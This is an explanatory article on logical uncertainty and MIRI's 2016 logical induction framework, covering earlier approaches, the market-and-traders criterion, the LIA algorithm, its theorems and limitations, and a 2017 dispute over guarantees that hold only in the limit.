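# Logical induction and whether language models made the problem of logical uncertainty moot

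## The problem of confidence in unproved mathematics, up to 2016

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth follows from what one accepts, but which one has not worked out. A mathematician who calls a conjecture likely is logically uncertain, and so is a programmer who guesses what a long program will print before running it. Standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty, and statisticians and philosophers have discussed the problem since at least 1950. In 2016 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, published a formal method called logical induction for assigning probabilities to such claims.

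The usual example is a far digit of π. Nobody has computed the 10^100th decimal digit or has the computing power to do so in a reasonable time. Yuan (2016) observed in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that most people, asked how likely it is to be a 7, would answer about 10%. The digit isn't random, since logic fixes its value, and in 2016 nobody had proved that the ten digits appear equally often in π. Still, 10% is a sensible answer. Each digit appears about a tenth of the time in the part of π computed so far, and someone who bet at even odds on a 7 at many far-off places should expect to lose a lot of money.

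Mathematicians make similar judgements all the time. Before trying any divisions, they can reasonably give a large number N a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Other judgements have no such formula. In the discussion under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield quoted the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional spaces. According to Morgan, experts had no consensus on it until William Thurston made it part of a much broader conjecture and gathered evidence for that one. They then came to believe the Poincaré conjecture too, although Thurston's work had no direct bearing on it. Their change of mind looks reasonable, but it is hard to say how much more confident they should have become.

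### Why the axioms rule out 10%

*Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three axioms of probability. No probability is negative. Every logical truth has probability 1. If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

If A implies B, then A cannot be more probable than B. B can be true in two mutually exclusive ways, with A or without it, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B). This rule seems harmless, and Hosni and Landes (2023) include it in their definition of a probability function on sentences in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*.

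Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, applied the rule to a digit of π. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then a long enough calculation proves it from the axioms of arithmetic. Given those axioms, any statement implies a provable one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7". The rule requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that implies it, so a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument makes "the digit is not a 7" certain and gives the 7 a probability of 0. The probability of a 7 must therefore be either 0 or 1, so it cannot be 10%.

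The argument assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, whether or not it has done the calculation. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrated this with a box that hides a complicated Rube Goldberg machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Under probability theory, a reasoner can be unsure which machine is in the box. But if it knows exactly which machine is there, it must also know where the ball will come out, even though anyone would be unsure of that if the machine were complicated enough.

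One can easily get around the result by naming one variable "φ" and another "not φ", leaving the two unconnected, and giving them any probabilities one likes. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, conceded that this breaks no axiom. But the names are then only labels, so such a distribution doesn't help in reasoning about logical claims. A useful distribution has to keep some of the logical connections and give up others, and most of the later work is about which ones to keep.

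### Coherence, Dutch books and calibration

A set of probabilities is coherent if it satisfies the laws of probability. Suppose a reasoner gives each of the ten possible values of the π digit a probability of 12%. Exactly one of the ten claims is true, so the probabilities should total 100%, but they total 120%, which makes the reasoner incoherent. Lowering each probability to 10% would correct the total.

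The same fault exposes the reasoner to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the reasoner's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. Suppose a bookie sells ten tickets, one for each possible value of the digit, and each pays $1 if its value is right. The reasoner gives each value a probability of 12%, so 12 cents is a fair price for a ticket, and the reasoner will buy all ten for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the reasoner loses 20 cents whatever the digit is. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used arguments of this kind in the early twentieth century to defend the laws of probability as rules for rational belief.

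The Dutch book argument is too strong for logical claims, because a reasoner could avoid every Dutch book only by being logically omniscient. The repaired reasoner puts 10% on every value of the digit, so a bookie who has computed the digit and knows it is a 7 can buy the 7 ticket from the reasoner for 10 cents and collect a dollar. The reasoner's loss of 90 cents counts as a Dutch book because the digit could not logically have been anything else, which made the loss certain from the start. As Garrabrant and colleagues noted, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, a bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks.

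Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. A reasoner who assigns 10% to "this digit is a 7" at a thousand places in π is calibrated on those claims if about a hundred of those digits are 7s. Probabilities can add up to 100% and still be poorly calibrated. For example, someone who gives 7 a probability of 91% and each other digit 1% will be badly wrong over many digits.

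### What the earlier responses left open

*Logical Induction* (2016) traces the observation that coherence requires omniscience back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Good also suggested a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited powers, and in 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking worked one out. He replaced what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. A reasoner who has not noticed that A implies B may then give A a higher probability than B, and has to correct the probabilities only after noticing the implication. Hacking weakened the Dutch book test to match, so that a Dutch book made by a bookie who knows more than the reasoner no longer shows the reasoner to be irrational.

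This permits a probability of 10% for a given value of the π digit, but it also permits 95%, as long as the other nine values share the remaining 5%. Garrabrant and colleagues' main complaint about such proposals was that relaxing the rule until someone proves the implication doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before the proof. Those are the probabilities we need for a far digit of π or a conjecture that stays open for a century.

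Daniel Garber's 1983 paper addressed a puzzle about science called the problem of old evidence. Scientists gain confidence in a new theory T when they find that it explains a fact E they have known for years. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on evidence, gives P(T given E) = P(E given T) × P(T) / P(E). If E is already certain and T entails it, P(E given T) and P(E) both equal 1, so P(T given E) equals P(T) and E adds no confidence. Garber answered that scientists gain confidence from learning that T entails E, and that this logical fact can have its own probability below 1 until they learn it.

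Corfield gave a worked example in the discussion under Yuan's post. You have derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend points out that if you set the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring, but you had not noticed that your formula yields it. If you had put 10% on the formula being wrong and passing this check anyway, its total probability of passing was 50% + 10% = 60%, and your confidence should rise to 50/60, or about 83%. The example is persuasive, but it depends on the 50% and the 10%, and Garber's approach gives no method for choosing them. Eells found faults in both Garber's arguments and Hacking's solution.

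The logician Haim Gaifman returned to the problem in 2004. He required coherence only over a limited set of sentences and the deductions that a reasoner with limited resources can carry out. A real reasoner could meet this requirement, but it does not by itself single out 10% as the probability for the digit.

Forty years earlier, in 1964, Gaifman had also supplied the mathematics that most formal work used. A complete theory settles every sentence of a formal language as true or false. Gaifman showed that a coherent assignment of probabilities amounts to a weighting of all the consistent complete theories, where a sentence's probability is the total weight of the theories that contain it. This works well for sentences that the axioms of arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, since only some complete theories include them. But every complete theory that includes the axioms also contains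 every theorem, so the digits of π are the same in all of them and therefore certain. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, described a coherent distribution as the state of knowledge a reasoner might reach after thinking forever.

A finite reasoner can at best approach that state in stages. Researchers at first hoped to choose a good weighting and compute better and better approximations to it. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive weighting in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the same year that no program can approximate it. Demski had already proposed another weighting in 2012 that a program can approximate. His scheme guarantees only where the probabilities end up, which is a problem for anyone interested in claims that are still unproved. A program could give the claim about the π digit a probability of 99% today and 3% tomorrow,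 switch to 0 or 1 when it finishes the calculation, and still approximate a coherent distribution.

### Why MIRI worked on the problem

In January 2015 MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper in which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein argued that no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet existed. They were concerned with the safety of AI systems more capable than people. They had argued in their research agenda that such a system would be logically uncertain nearly all the time, because it would have to judge the consequences of plans and the effects of running software without working everything out in advance. To trust the system, one would want to know what it means to reason well under such uncertainty.

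In September 2016 Soares, then MIRI's executive director, restated the aim as "a theory of probabilistic reasoning under deductive limitations", which he thought would make it easier to design systems whose reasoning people understand in principle. He did not expect practical AI systems to be built on logic. MIRI studied sentences of logic mainly because mathematicians already had good tools for them, and because a claim such as "this program outputs 7" is easy to write as one. Soares answered the complaint that MIRI's methods took exponential time by saying "we're not looking for practical algorithms." The existing ideal theories of induction were not computable, so he considered even an impractically slow algorithm progress.

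Soares and Fallenstein defended this way of working by analogy with chess. No computer can search the full tree of possible games, but the idea of that tree explains what a practical chess program approximates. They were betting that reasoning has a similar ideal at its core, and that finding it would make real systems safer. Soares attributed much of the disagreement with outside advisers to different views of how hard it would be to make AI safe without such understanding.

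### Two requirements, and an algorithm for each

With no accepted theory to start from, the MIRI group listed properties that a good reasoner should have and asked which were achievable. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (April 2016) singled out two. The first was respecting known logical relations. Well before it can run a program, a reasoner should see that at most one of the claims "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" is true, and give them probabilities that add up to no more than 1. The second was learning statistical patterns. After seeing many digits of π, a reasoner should assign a probability of about 10% to a 7 at a position too far along for it to compute, even without a proof that the digits are evenly distributed.

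*Inductive Coherence* dealt with logical relations. Garrabrant and colleagues considered reasoners, which are programs that assign probabilities to sentences in numbered stages, and infinite lists of sentences whose nth entry another program can generate in time polynomial in n. Their central condition is that if, for every n, it is provable that exactly one of the nth sentences on three such lists is true, then the probabilities the reasoner gives those three sentences at stage n must approach a total of 1 as n grows. This must hold even if the lengths of the proofs grow faster than exponentially. It follows that if such a list contains only theorems, the reasoner's probabilities for them approach 1, even if the reasoner has found none of the proofs.

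Their algorithm is a variant of Demski's. It draws random programs, with short ones more likely, and treats each program's output as a list of sentences. It accepts a list if a search through proofs up to a certain length finds no contradiction with the lists already accepted, and otherwise discards it. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up among the accepted sentences. At each stage, the algorithm draws more programs and searches longer proofs than at the last.

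A reasonable estimator should assign a 10% probability to the 10^100th digit of π being a 7. In their paper's conclusion, Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that they had no reason to expect an inductively coherent estimator to do so.

In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied the statistical patterns and left logic aside. They treated the task as a forecasting problem in which a learner sees the results of small computations and must predict those of larger ones, which arrive after delays that grow without limit. The learner can draw on a pool of forecasters but must work out which to trust. They mainly considered random outcomes, for which "the correct probability" has a clear meaning, and so avoided the question of what it could mean for a fixed digit.

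The delays cause a problem that ordinary learning methods cannot handle. Suppose forecasters must predict a fair coin once before seeing it land, a second coin ten times, a third a hundred times, and so on. The penalty for each forecast is the square of its error. An honest forecaster always says 50% and loses a quarter of a point each time. A gambler always says 100% heads and loses either nothing or a full point. If the first three coins land tails and the fourth lands heads, the gambler has lost 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 points, and the honest forecaster has lost 1,111 quarter-points, or about 278. A learner that trusts whoever has the lowest total will follow the gambler, because one lucky guess on the latest coin outweighs everything before it. Soares later pointed out that exponentially weighted averaging, a standard way of combining forecasters, fails on this example.

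Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an algorithm, EvOp, that compares two forecasters only on forecasts made after the outcome of the previous one in the comparison was known. In the coin example, this leaves one forecast per coin, so the gambler loses an average of half a point per coin and the honest forecaster a quarter, and EvOp can tell them apart. They proved that if some forecaster in the pool makes the best possible predictions on a given subsequence, EvOp's performance there converges to that forecaster's. It is a demanding condition that the pool already contain an ideal forecaster for the pattern in question, and they call their bounds on how long convergence takes "very, very weak".

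By the spring of 2016 MIRI had a method for each requirement but had not combined them. Soares wrote that the simple brute-force methods "don't mesh very well", which surprised him more than either result. The two constructions suggest why. In the inductive-coherence algorithm, evidence matters only when it contradicts a random program's list of sentences and so eliminates it. No program gains weight for having been right about nine digits in ten. EvOp does reward past success, but it treats each outcome as a separate item of data, and its scoring does not connect the forecast for a sentence with the forecast for the sentence's negation. Adding a track record to the first algorithm, or logical constraints to the second, would have meant rebuilding it. That April, MIRI left open whether a single algorithm could have both properties, and the attempts to find one led to logical induction.

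## The logical induction result of September 2016

The method that met both requirements treats probabilities as prices. In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor published *Logical Induction*, which sets a single test for a reasoner's probabilities and gives a program that passes it. The test weakens the usual ban on Dutch books. A reasoner may lose money to a bookie who knows more, but no program that runs in reasonable time may win an unlimited amount from it while risking only a limited amount.

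Logical induction uses money as a common measure for knowledge of logical relations between claims and knowledge of statistical patterns among them. MIRI's earlier algorithms had no such measure. One betting program may profit when the probabilities of a claim and its negation don't add up to 1, and another may profit when prices don't reflect that nine in ten claims of some type turn out true. Because both profits are in dollars, the prices in a single market can reflect both kinds of knowledge.

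### Prices, proofs and traders

The reasoner works day by day. A deductive process is a program that proves theorems and adds them to a list. The list on day n, written Dₙ, includes everything from the day before. The MIRI team's standard example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and Dₙ contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

On day n the reasoner gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability that φ is true. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The reasoner must buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at the day's price. The sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, … is the market, and a program must be able to compute it.

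A trading strategy for day n is a set of orders:

Tₙ = ξ₁ · (φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ · (φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ))

Each bracket stands for one share bought at today's price, and each ξ is the number of shares to buy, or to sell if it is negative. The ξs may depend on all prices up to and including today's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in prices makes only a tiny change in the orders.

Continuity matters because prices and orders depend on each other. Suppose χ is the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and worth buying; otherwise, it is false and worth selling. A strategy that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

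A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day. It is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Efficient traders can therefore compute for longer as the days pass, but they can't run the enormous computations whose results they bet on.

To measure how a trader is doing, the MIRI team valued its shares in unsettled sentences using worlds. A world W assigns every sentence true (1) or false (0). It is propositionally consistent with Dₙ if it makes everything in Dₙ true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Such a world cannot make both φ and "not φ" true, but it can make the same digit of π both a 6 and a 7, as long as Dₙ does not yet rule that out. After n days, the trader's cash and shares are together worth W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) in world W.

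Now collect these values for every day and for every world consistent with the theorems of that day:

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W is propositionally consistent with Dₙ }

A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how much it could lose but no limit to how much it could have gained. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and any market that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor.

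For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process proves the sentence, the shares are worthless in some worlds, so the trader risks another 50 cents each day. After the proof, every share is worth a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents a day without end. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses are limited and its gains are not. A gambler who keeps raising the stakes doesn't count as an exploiter, however much it might win, because its possible losses have no limit.

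### Two traders and the prices they rule out

Suppose the reasoner prices a conjecture φ at $0.60 and its negation at $0.50 every day. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.10. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every propositionally consistent world, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 10 cents. After a thousand days of this, the trader is $100 ahead in every such world and has never been behind in any. It can do this without understanding φ or having an opinion about whether φ is true.

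A logical inductor therefore cannot keep these prices, and a small change to the trader shows that the inductor cannot keep returning to them either. Let g be the gap, Pₙ(φ) + Pₙ(not φ) − 1, which is 0.10 here. A trader that sells g shares of each sentence gains g², or one cent. If the prices add up to less than 1, g is negative, so the trader buys instead and still gains g². This strategy is continuous, as the rules require. If the gap returned to 10 cents on infinitely many days, the trader's gains would grow without limit. The gap must therefore shrink towards zero, though the criterion does not determine how quickly.

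A trader can make this kind of profit even if no share ever pays out. *Logical Induction* gives an example in which the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process proves "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10 together. The trader is then at least $5 ahead, even if the deductive process never settles either sentence.

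A different sort of trader profits from a frequency that the market has failed to learn. Suppose a program can quickly write down an endless series of claims that take far longer to settle. 70% of them turn out true, and no efficient method, even one that watches the market's prices, can pick out an endless subset with any other frequency. The MIRI team called such a series pseudorandom with frequency 70%. If the reasoner prices each new claim at 60 cents, a trader can buy shares that pay 70 cents on average. After a thousand settled purchases, it has spent $600 and collected about $700.

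The proofs may fall further and further behind the trader's purchases. If it still bought a share every day, it would pile up unsettled shares, and some world would make all of them worthless, so its possible losses would have no limit. It therefore buys a new share only after the deductive process has settled the last one, which keeps at most 60 cents at risk on open claims. It may lose money in a bad run at the start, but the frequency of true claims among its purchases settles at 70%, so its total loss stays finite.

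Because it waits, the trader skips most of the claims, but the definition of pseudorandomness guarantees that 70% of those it buys are still true. EvOp had relied on the same kind of waiting. A second trader does the opposite and sells when the price is too high. Together, the two traders force the price of the nth claim on day n towards 0.70.

### The algorithm

LIA, the algorithm in *Logical Induction*, has to make a market safe against infinitely many traders. It merges them into a single trader with a known strategy, because a market can easily be made safe against one such trader.

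LIA first lists the traders by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. Each day, it runs each program for at most the number of steps its polynomial allows. A program that hasn't produced a valid strategy by then makes no trades that day. The list includes every efficient trader and no slow ones.

LIA next caps losses by making, for each trader and each whole-dollar budget b, a copy that cannot lose more than b dollars. The copy places the same orders as the original, scaled down where necessary to keep its total loss to at most b dollars in every world consistent with the day's theorems. If the original has already lost b dollars in some such world, the copy stops trading permanently. A trader that never loses as much as b dollars is unaffected, so an exploiter keeps all its winnings under a large enough budget.

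LIA then combines the copies into a single firm. Trader k joins on day k, and the firm multiplies the orders of its copy with budget b by 1/2^(k+b). The firm can lose at most $2, because b/2^(k+b) summed over all k and b is 2. If trader 5 could win without limit on a budget of $3, the firm would get 1/256 of those winnings, which is also unlimited. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too.

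LIA must then find prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. It has the firm's formula for the day's orders before it sets the day's prices. Suppose a rule adjusts trial prices by raising each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or lowering it by the number the firm would sell, stopping at 0 or 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous rule of this kind always leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, for each sentence, the firm either does not trade, buys at the full $1, or sells for nothing, so it cannot make money in any world.

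An example with one sentence shows how the firm combines its traders' orders. Suppose that at price p one trader orders 2 × (0.80 − p) shares and another orders 0.50 − p. Their combined order is 2.1 − 3p shares, which is zero at a price of 0.70. At that price the first trader buys a fifth of a share and the second sells a fifth, so the firm makes no net trade. The market's probability for the sentence is this price, an average of 0.80 and 0.50 weighted by how strongly each trader responds to the price.

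The fixed point may not consist of fractions that a program can write down. LIA therefore searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The firm can then gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and a dollar in total. This means the firm does not exploit the market, so no efficient trader does either. LIA is therefore a logical inductor.

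*Logical Induction* gives no figure for LIA's running time, which the MIRI team called "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions. The steps above show that LIA is too slow to be practical, and the team wrote of its "abysmal runtime". Each day it tries one list of prices after another, and for each list it may have to check the firm's gains under every assignment of true and false to the sentences traded, a number that doubles with each extra sentence.

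### What follows from the criterion

The theorems hold for every logical inductor, not only for LIA. Most of the proofs assume that the prices lack some good property, then describe an efficient trader that would exploit the fault.

The price of each sentence converges to a limit, written P∞(φ). If it didn't, it would fall below some level, say 40 cents, and rise above some higher one, say 60 cents, infinitely often. Without predicting the swings, a trader that never holds more than one share could buy below 40 cents and sell above 60, gaining at least 20 cents each time.

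The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Gaifman's work from 1964 reduces this to three conditions: theorems have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences add. If the price of a theorem stayed near 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day for a sure gain of about 10 cents. If the price of "A or B" differed from the combined price of two mutually exclusive sentences A and B, a trader could buy whichever was cheaper and sell the other. Demski's scheme of 2012 already had coherent limits, so logical induction is new mainly in what it guarantees before the proofs arrive.

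If a sentence is never proved or refuted, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1, a property the MIRI team called non-dogmatism. Suppose the price of such a sentence fell towards zero. A trader with one dollar could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on, eventually holding any number of shares. Some world always makes the sentence true, so the trader's possible gains would have no limit.

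A less welcome consequence of non-dogmatism is that no logical inductor can have a computable bound on how long the price of a provable sentence takes to converge to 1. Suppose a program could give, for any provable sentence and any margin, the day after which the price stays within that margin of 1. You could then test whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price is ever outside a margin after the day given for it. The price of an unprovable sentence has a limit below 1, so it would eventually fail this check. But no program can decide provability in a theory that can describe computations, so the bound cannot be computable.

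The criterion also does not constrain prices over any finite stretch of time. If every price in a logical inductor is set to zero on day 23, it still satisfies the criterion. Critics soon objected that the theorems give only asymptotic guarantees.

A logical inductor can learn a pattern among theorems before their proofs are found. If some program can write down the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on in polynomial time, then Pₙ(φₙ), the probability given to φₙ on day n, approaches 1 as n grows, even if φₙ won't be proved until long after day n. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. Running the program proves each case, but the runs take longer and longer. For large n, a logical inductor gives "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" a probability near 1 by day n, when the run may be far from finished.

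The proof needs only a trader that buys a share whenever the price of the day's theorem is below, say, 90 cents, waits for the theorem to be proved, collects a dollar and repeats. If the market kept underpricing theorems this way, the trader's profits would grow without limit while it never risked more than a dollar. The MIRI team compared the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy receiving formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. In this story, after checking enough of them, Hardy begins to trust new ones that he can't prove.

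Similar trading enforces logical relations. It secures the central condition of inductive coherence and goes further, because market prices come to respect any linear inequality between truth values that an efficient program can list.

**Learning frequencies.** The argument about the 70% trader also proves the general theorem that if a series of claims is pseudorandom with frequency p, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches p. *Logical Induction* applies this to digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that no trader could compute the digits in time. If no efficient method can predict which of those digits are 7s, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10%. Inductive coherence could not supply this answer. But the result depends on that assumption about π, and it holds only in the long run, so the price for any one digit on a particular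 day may not be 10%.

The paper also has results on calibration, but a reasoner's calibration can look very poor on most days even when its probabilities are sensible. Suppose claims arrive in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every claim in a block has the same truth value, which depends on whether some far digit of π is even. A reasoner that cannot compute the digits should assign each claim a probability of 50%. Yet after a long block of true claims, nearly all the claims it has given 50% will have been true, and after an even longer block of false ones, nearly all will have been false.

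The calibration theorem allows for this. If a logical inductor prices infinitely many claims at about 80%, the fraction of them that are true either settles at about 80% or keeps returning to it. For the blocks, a stronger version of the frequency theorem shows that the prices do approach 50%, as long as the digits are hard to predict.

A logical inductor comes to assign accurate probabilities to sentences about its own prices. It is computable, so sentences of arithmetic can describe those prices. One such sentence is "the price of φₙ on day n is between 60 and 70 cents". As n grows, the probability of this sentence approaches 1 if the price is clearly inside the range, and 0 if it is clearly outside. A trader can respond to today's prices directly, while the deductive process may need a long time to recompute them, so the trader can buy true sentences at low prices until the market corrects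 them. The theorem leaves out prices very close to the edge of the range because continuous traders cannot respond to arbitrarily small differences.

**Resistance to the liar paradox.** The liar sentence is "this sentence is false". The market version is "this sentence's price on day n is below 80 cents". If the price that day is 70 cents, the sentence is true, and a trader that buys it makes 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and a trader that sells it keeps the 90 cents. Traders would exploit either error if it kept recurring, so the price approaches 80 cents.

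When a claim says that a logical inductor will give it a probability below 80%, the inductor's probability for that claim gets so close to 80% that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. "Logical Induction" compares this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how sure you are that at 10 tomorrow morning you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Growing sure that you will raises your probability, which makes the claim look false, and doubting it lowers your probability again, so you end up hovering around 80%.

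A logical inductor comes to trust its future beliefs, in the sense that its price today for a claim φ approaches its expectation today of φ's price on a chosen later day. That expectation can be built from the prices of tickets. Suppose there are ten tickets, which pay 10 cents each if the later price of φ exceeds 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 cents. Together they pay roughly the later price, so their total price today is roughly its expected value. If the tickets now cost 70 cents in all and φ costs 60, a trader could sell the tickets, buy φ and keep the 10 cents left over. On the later day, it would sell φ and use the money to pay what it owed on the tickets. With finer tickets, the payout matches the later price of φ as closely as one likes, so a logical inductor cannot keep allowing this trade.

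A further theorem is, roughly, that a logical inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later probability for φ being above 95%, is at least 95%. Liar sentences need an exception. If φ is the sentence "φ's later probability will be below 50%", then supposing that the later probability is 50% or more makes φ false. The MIRI team allowed for this by replacing the sharp cutoff with a gradual one, so the theorem doesn't require the inductor to rely on its later probability where doing so would be a mistake.

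### What the authors said they had not done

The five researchers described logical induction as a "partial solution". They opened with a list of 17 properties that people had proposed for good reasoning about logical claims, and stated that their algorithm has the first twelve. They had designed it for only two of these, being computable and hard to exploit in practice, and the other ten followed. They took this as evidence that the logical induction criterion captures part of good reasoning. The argument has some force, since many of the ten had been proposed decades before the criterion. But they granted that there was "ample room to disagree" about how well the algorithm achieves some of the twelve, such as those it meets only in the limit.

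They listed three properties that the algorithm lacks:

- **Certainty about general laws.** Gaifman had asked that a reasoner's confidence in a claim about all numbers should approach 1 as it sees more and more of the cases confirmed.
- **Efficiency.** The algorithm should be fast enough to use.
- **Decision rationality.** One should be able to direct the reasoner to the claims that matter for a decision, and it should spend no more effort on them than it needs.

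A logical inductor does not become certain of every true general law, and no computable method could do so while also being coherent in the limit. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is an example. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability that no proof in Peano arithmetic of up to f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction approaches 1 as n grows. But Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute its own consistency, if it is consistent, so the inductor's probability that no contradiction exists at all stays below 1 in the limit.

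The researchers wrote that they did not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compared their result to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No program can carry out Solomonoff's method, but practical methods that combine many predictors share its basic idea and often work well. The researchers suggested trying a practical version of logical induction with a narrow subject, very simple traders and approximate prices. They wrote that experiments were still needed to find out whether it would learn to respect logical patterns in practice.

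Because LIA lacks decision rationality, nobody can direct it to concentrate on a particular problem, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It prices whatever the traders on its list trade. The researchers imagined a separate program that directs its own effort and queries a logical inductor about which other facts might bear on the conjecture, but they called such ideas "purely speculative".

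They judged the last two properties on the list "interesting but unclear". One is giving sensible answers to counterpossible questions, which ask what would follow if something logically impossible were true. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of a kind that many experts thought did not exist. The theorem was proved a year later, and by the rules of logic anything now follows from its being false. A logical inductor has to keep prices for both possibilities until the proof arrives, and those prices may well be reasonable. But the probability that the theorem is false goes to 0 in the limit, and *Logical Induction* gives no guarantee about probabilities conditional on the theorem being false.

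This matters for decisions as well as for mathematics. A deterministic program may still need to compare its options by working out what would happen if it output each of them, even though all but one of those outputs are logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein had argued that designing reliable decision-making programs depends on reasoning well about such impossible cases.

The other unclear case is the problem of old evidence, which Garber had tried to solve. The researchers' example was Einstein's theory of general relativity, which gained strong support by explaining a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit. A logical inductor keeps getting better at finding patterns in data it already has, so it reuses old evidence in a weak sense. But it finds its "theories" by working through all polynomial-time methods of spotting patterns. The researchers conceded that this gives little insight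 into how to invent a good theory, which was the hard part of Einstein's work.

In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged another gap: they described the way a logical inductor updates its probabilities as "not very transparent" and left open whether someone could find a more principled account of the individual steps. A trader's profit explains why a bad pattern of prices cannot last forever, but not why a particular conjecture has a price of 0.62 today. This gap may matter more than the running time for Soares's aim of systems whose reasoning people understand.

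## The dispute over guarantees that hold only in the limit, 2016–2017

In the introduction to *Logical Induction*, the MIRI team listed as a drawback that its algorithm's properties hold "either asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit". An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that something holds eventually, without specifying when. But the team also noted that the algorithm strongly resembles ensemble methods, popular machine-learning techniques that combine many predictors. A reader could take this as a reason to expect practical algorithms based on it.

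In 2017 a blogger named Rob argued in an essay that guarantees that hold only in the limit are too weak to support much optimism. He accepted the theorems but objected to the criterion they follow from, and he thought the comparison with ensemble methods was misleading. He then debated the point on a research forum, mostly with Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who had adapted the same idea to forecasting. Another participant, Alex, shared Rob's worry and backed it with an argument from computability theory.

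### Why a guarantee for each trader does not cover all of them

Suppose a trader can earn a dollar a day from a fault in a market's prices. In one market the fault disappears after a week, and in another after 10^100 days. The trader's winnings are finite in both cases, so both markets can meet the logical induction criterion. Rob complained that the criterion depends only on whether a trader can profit without limit, not on how quickly the market corrects the fault.

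This gets worse when there are infinitely many faults. Fault k is the one that trader k exploits. Convergence is pointwise if, for any margin ε, each fault has its own day, N(k, ε), after which it stays smaller than ε. Convergence is uniform if a single day, N(ε), works for every fault. If fault k disappears on day 10^k, every fault disappears eventually, so the convergence is pointwise. But only the first six have gone by day one million, and infinitely many remain on any later day.

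The theorems about logical inductors are pointwise in this sense. The construction of LIA shows why, since trader k joins the firm only on day k. On day one million, the prices reflect at most a million traders. To know whether the market has learned a particular pattern by then, you need to know whether a trader that enforces the pattern has joined, and the criterion gives no information about that. The same is true of learning lists of theorems before their proofs arrive, since there may be no day by which the market has learned all the lists.

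In Rob's thought experiment, someone secretly changes LIA so that it stops adding traders after some unimaginably large number. The proof that LIA is a logical inductor no longer works, because infinitely many traders never join, but nobody running it would see a different price in their lifetime. The full criterion therefore can't be what makes the early prices good or bad.

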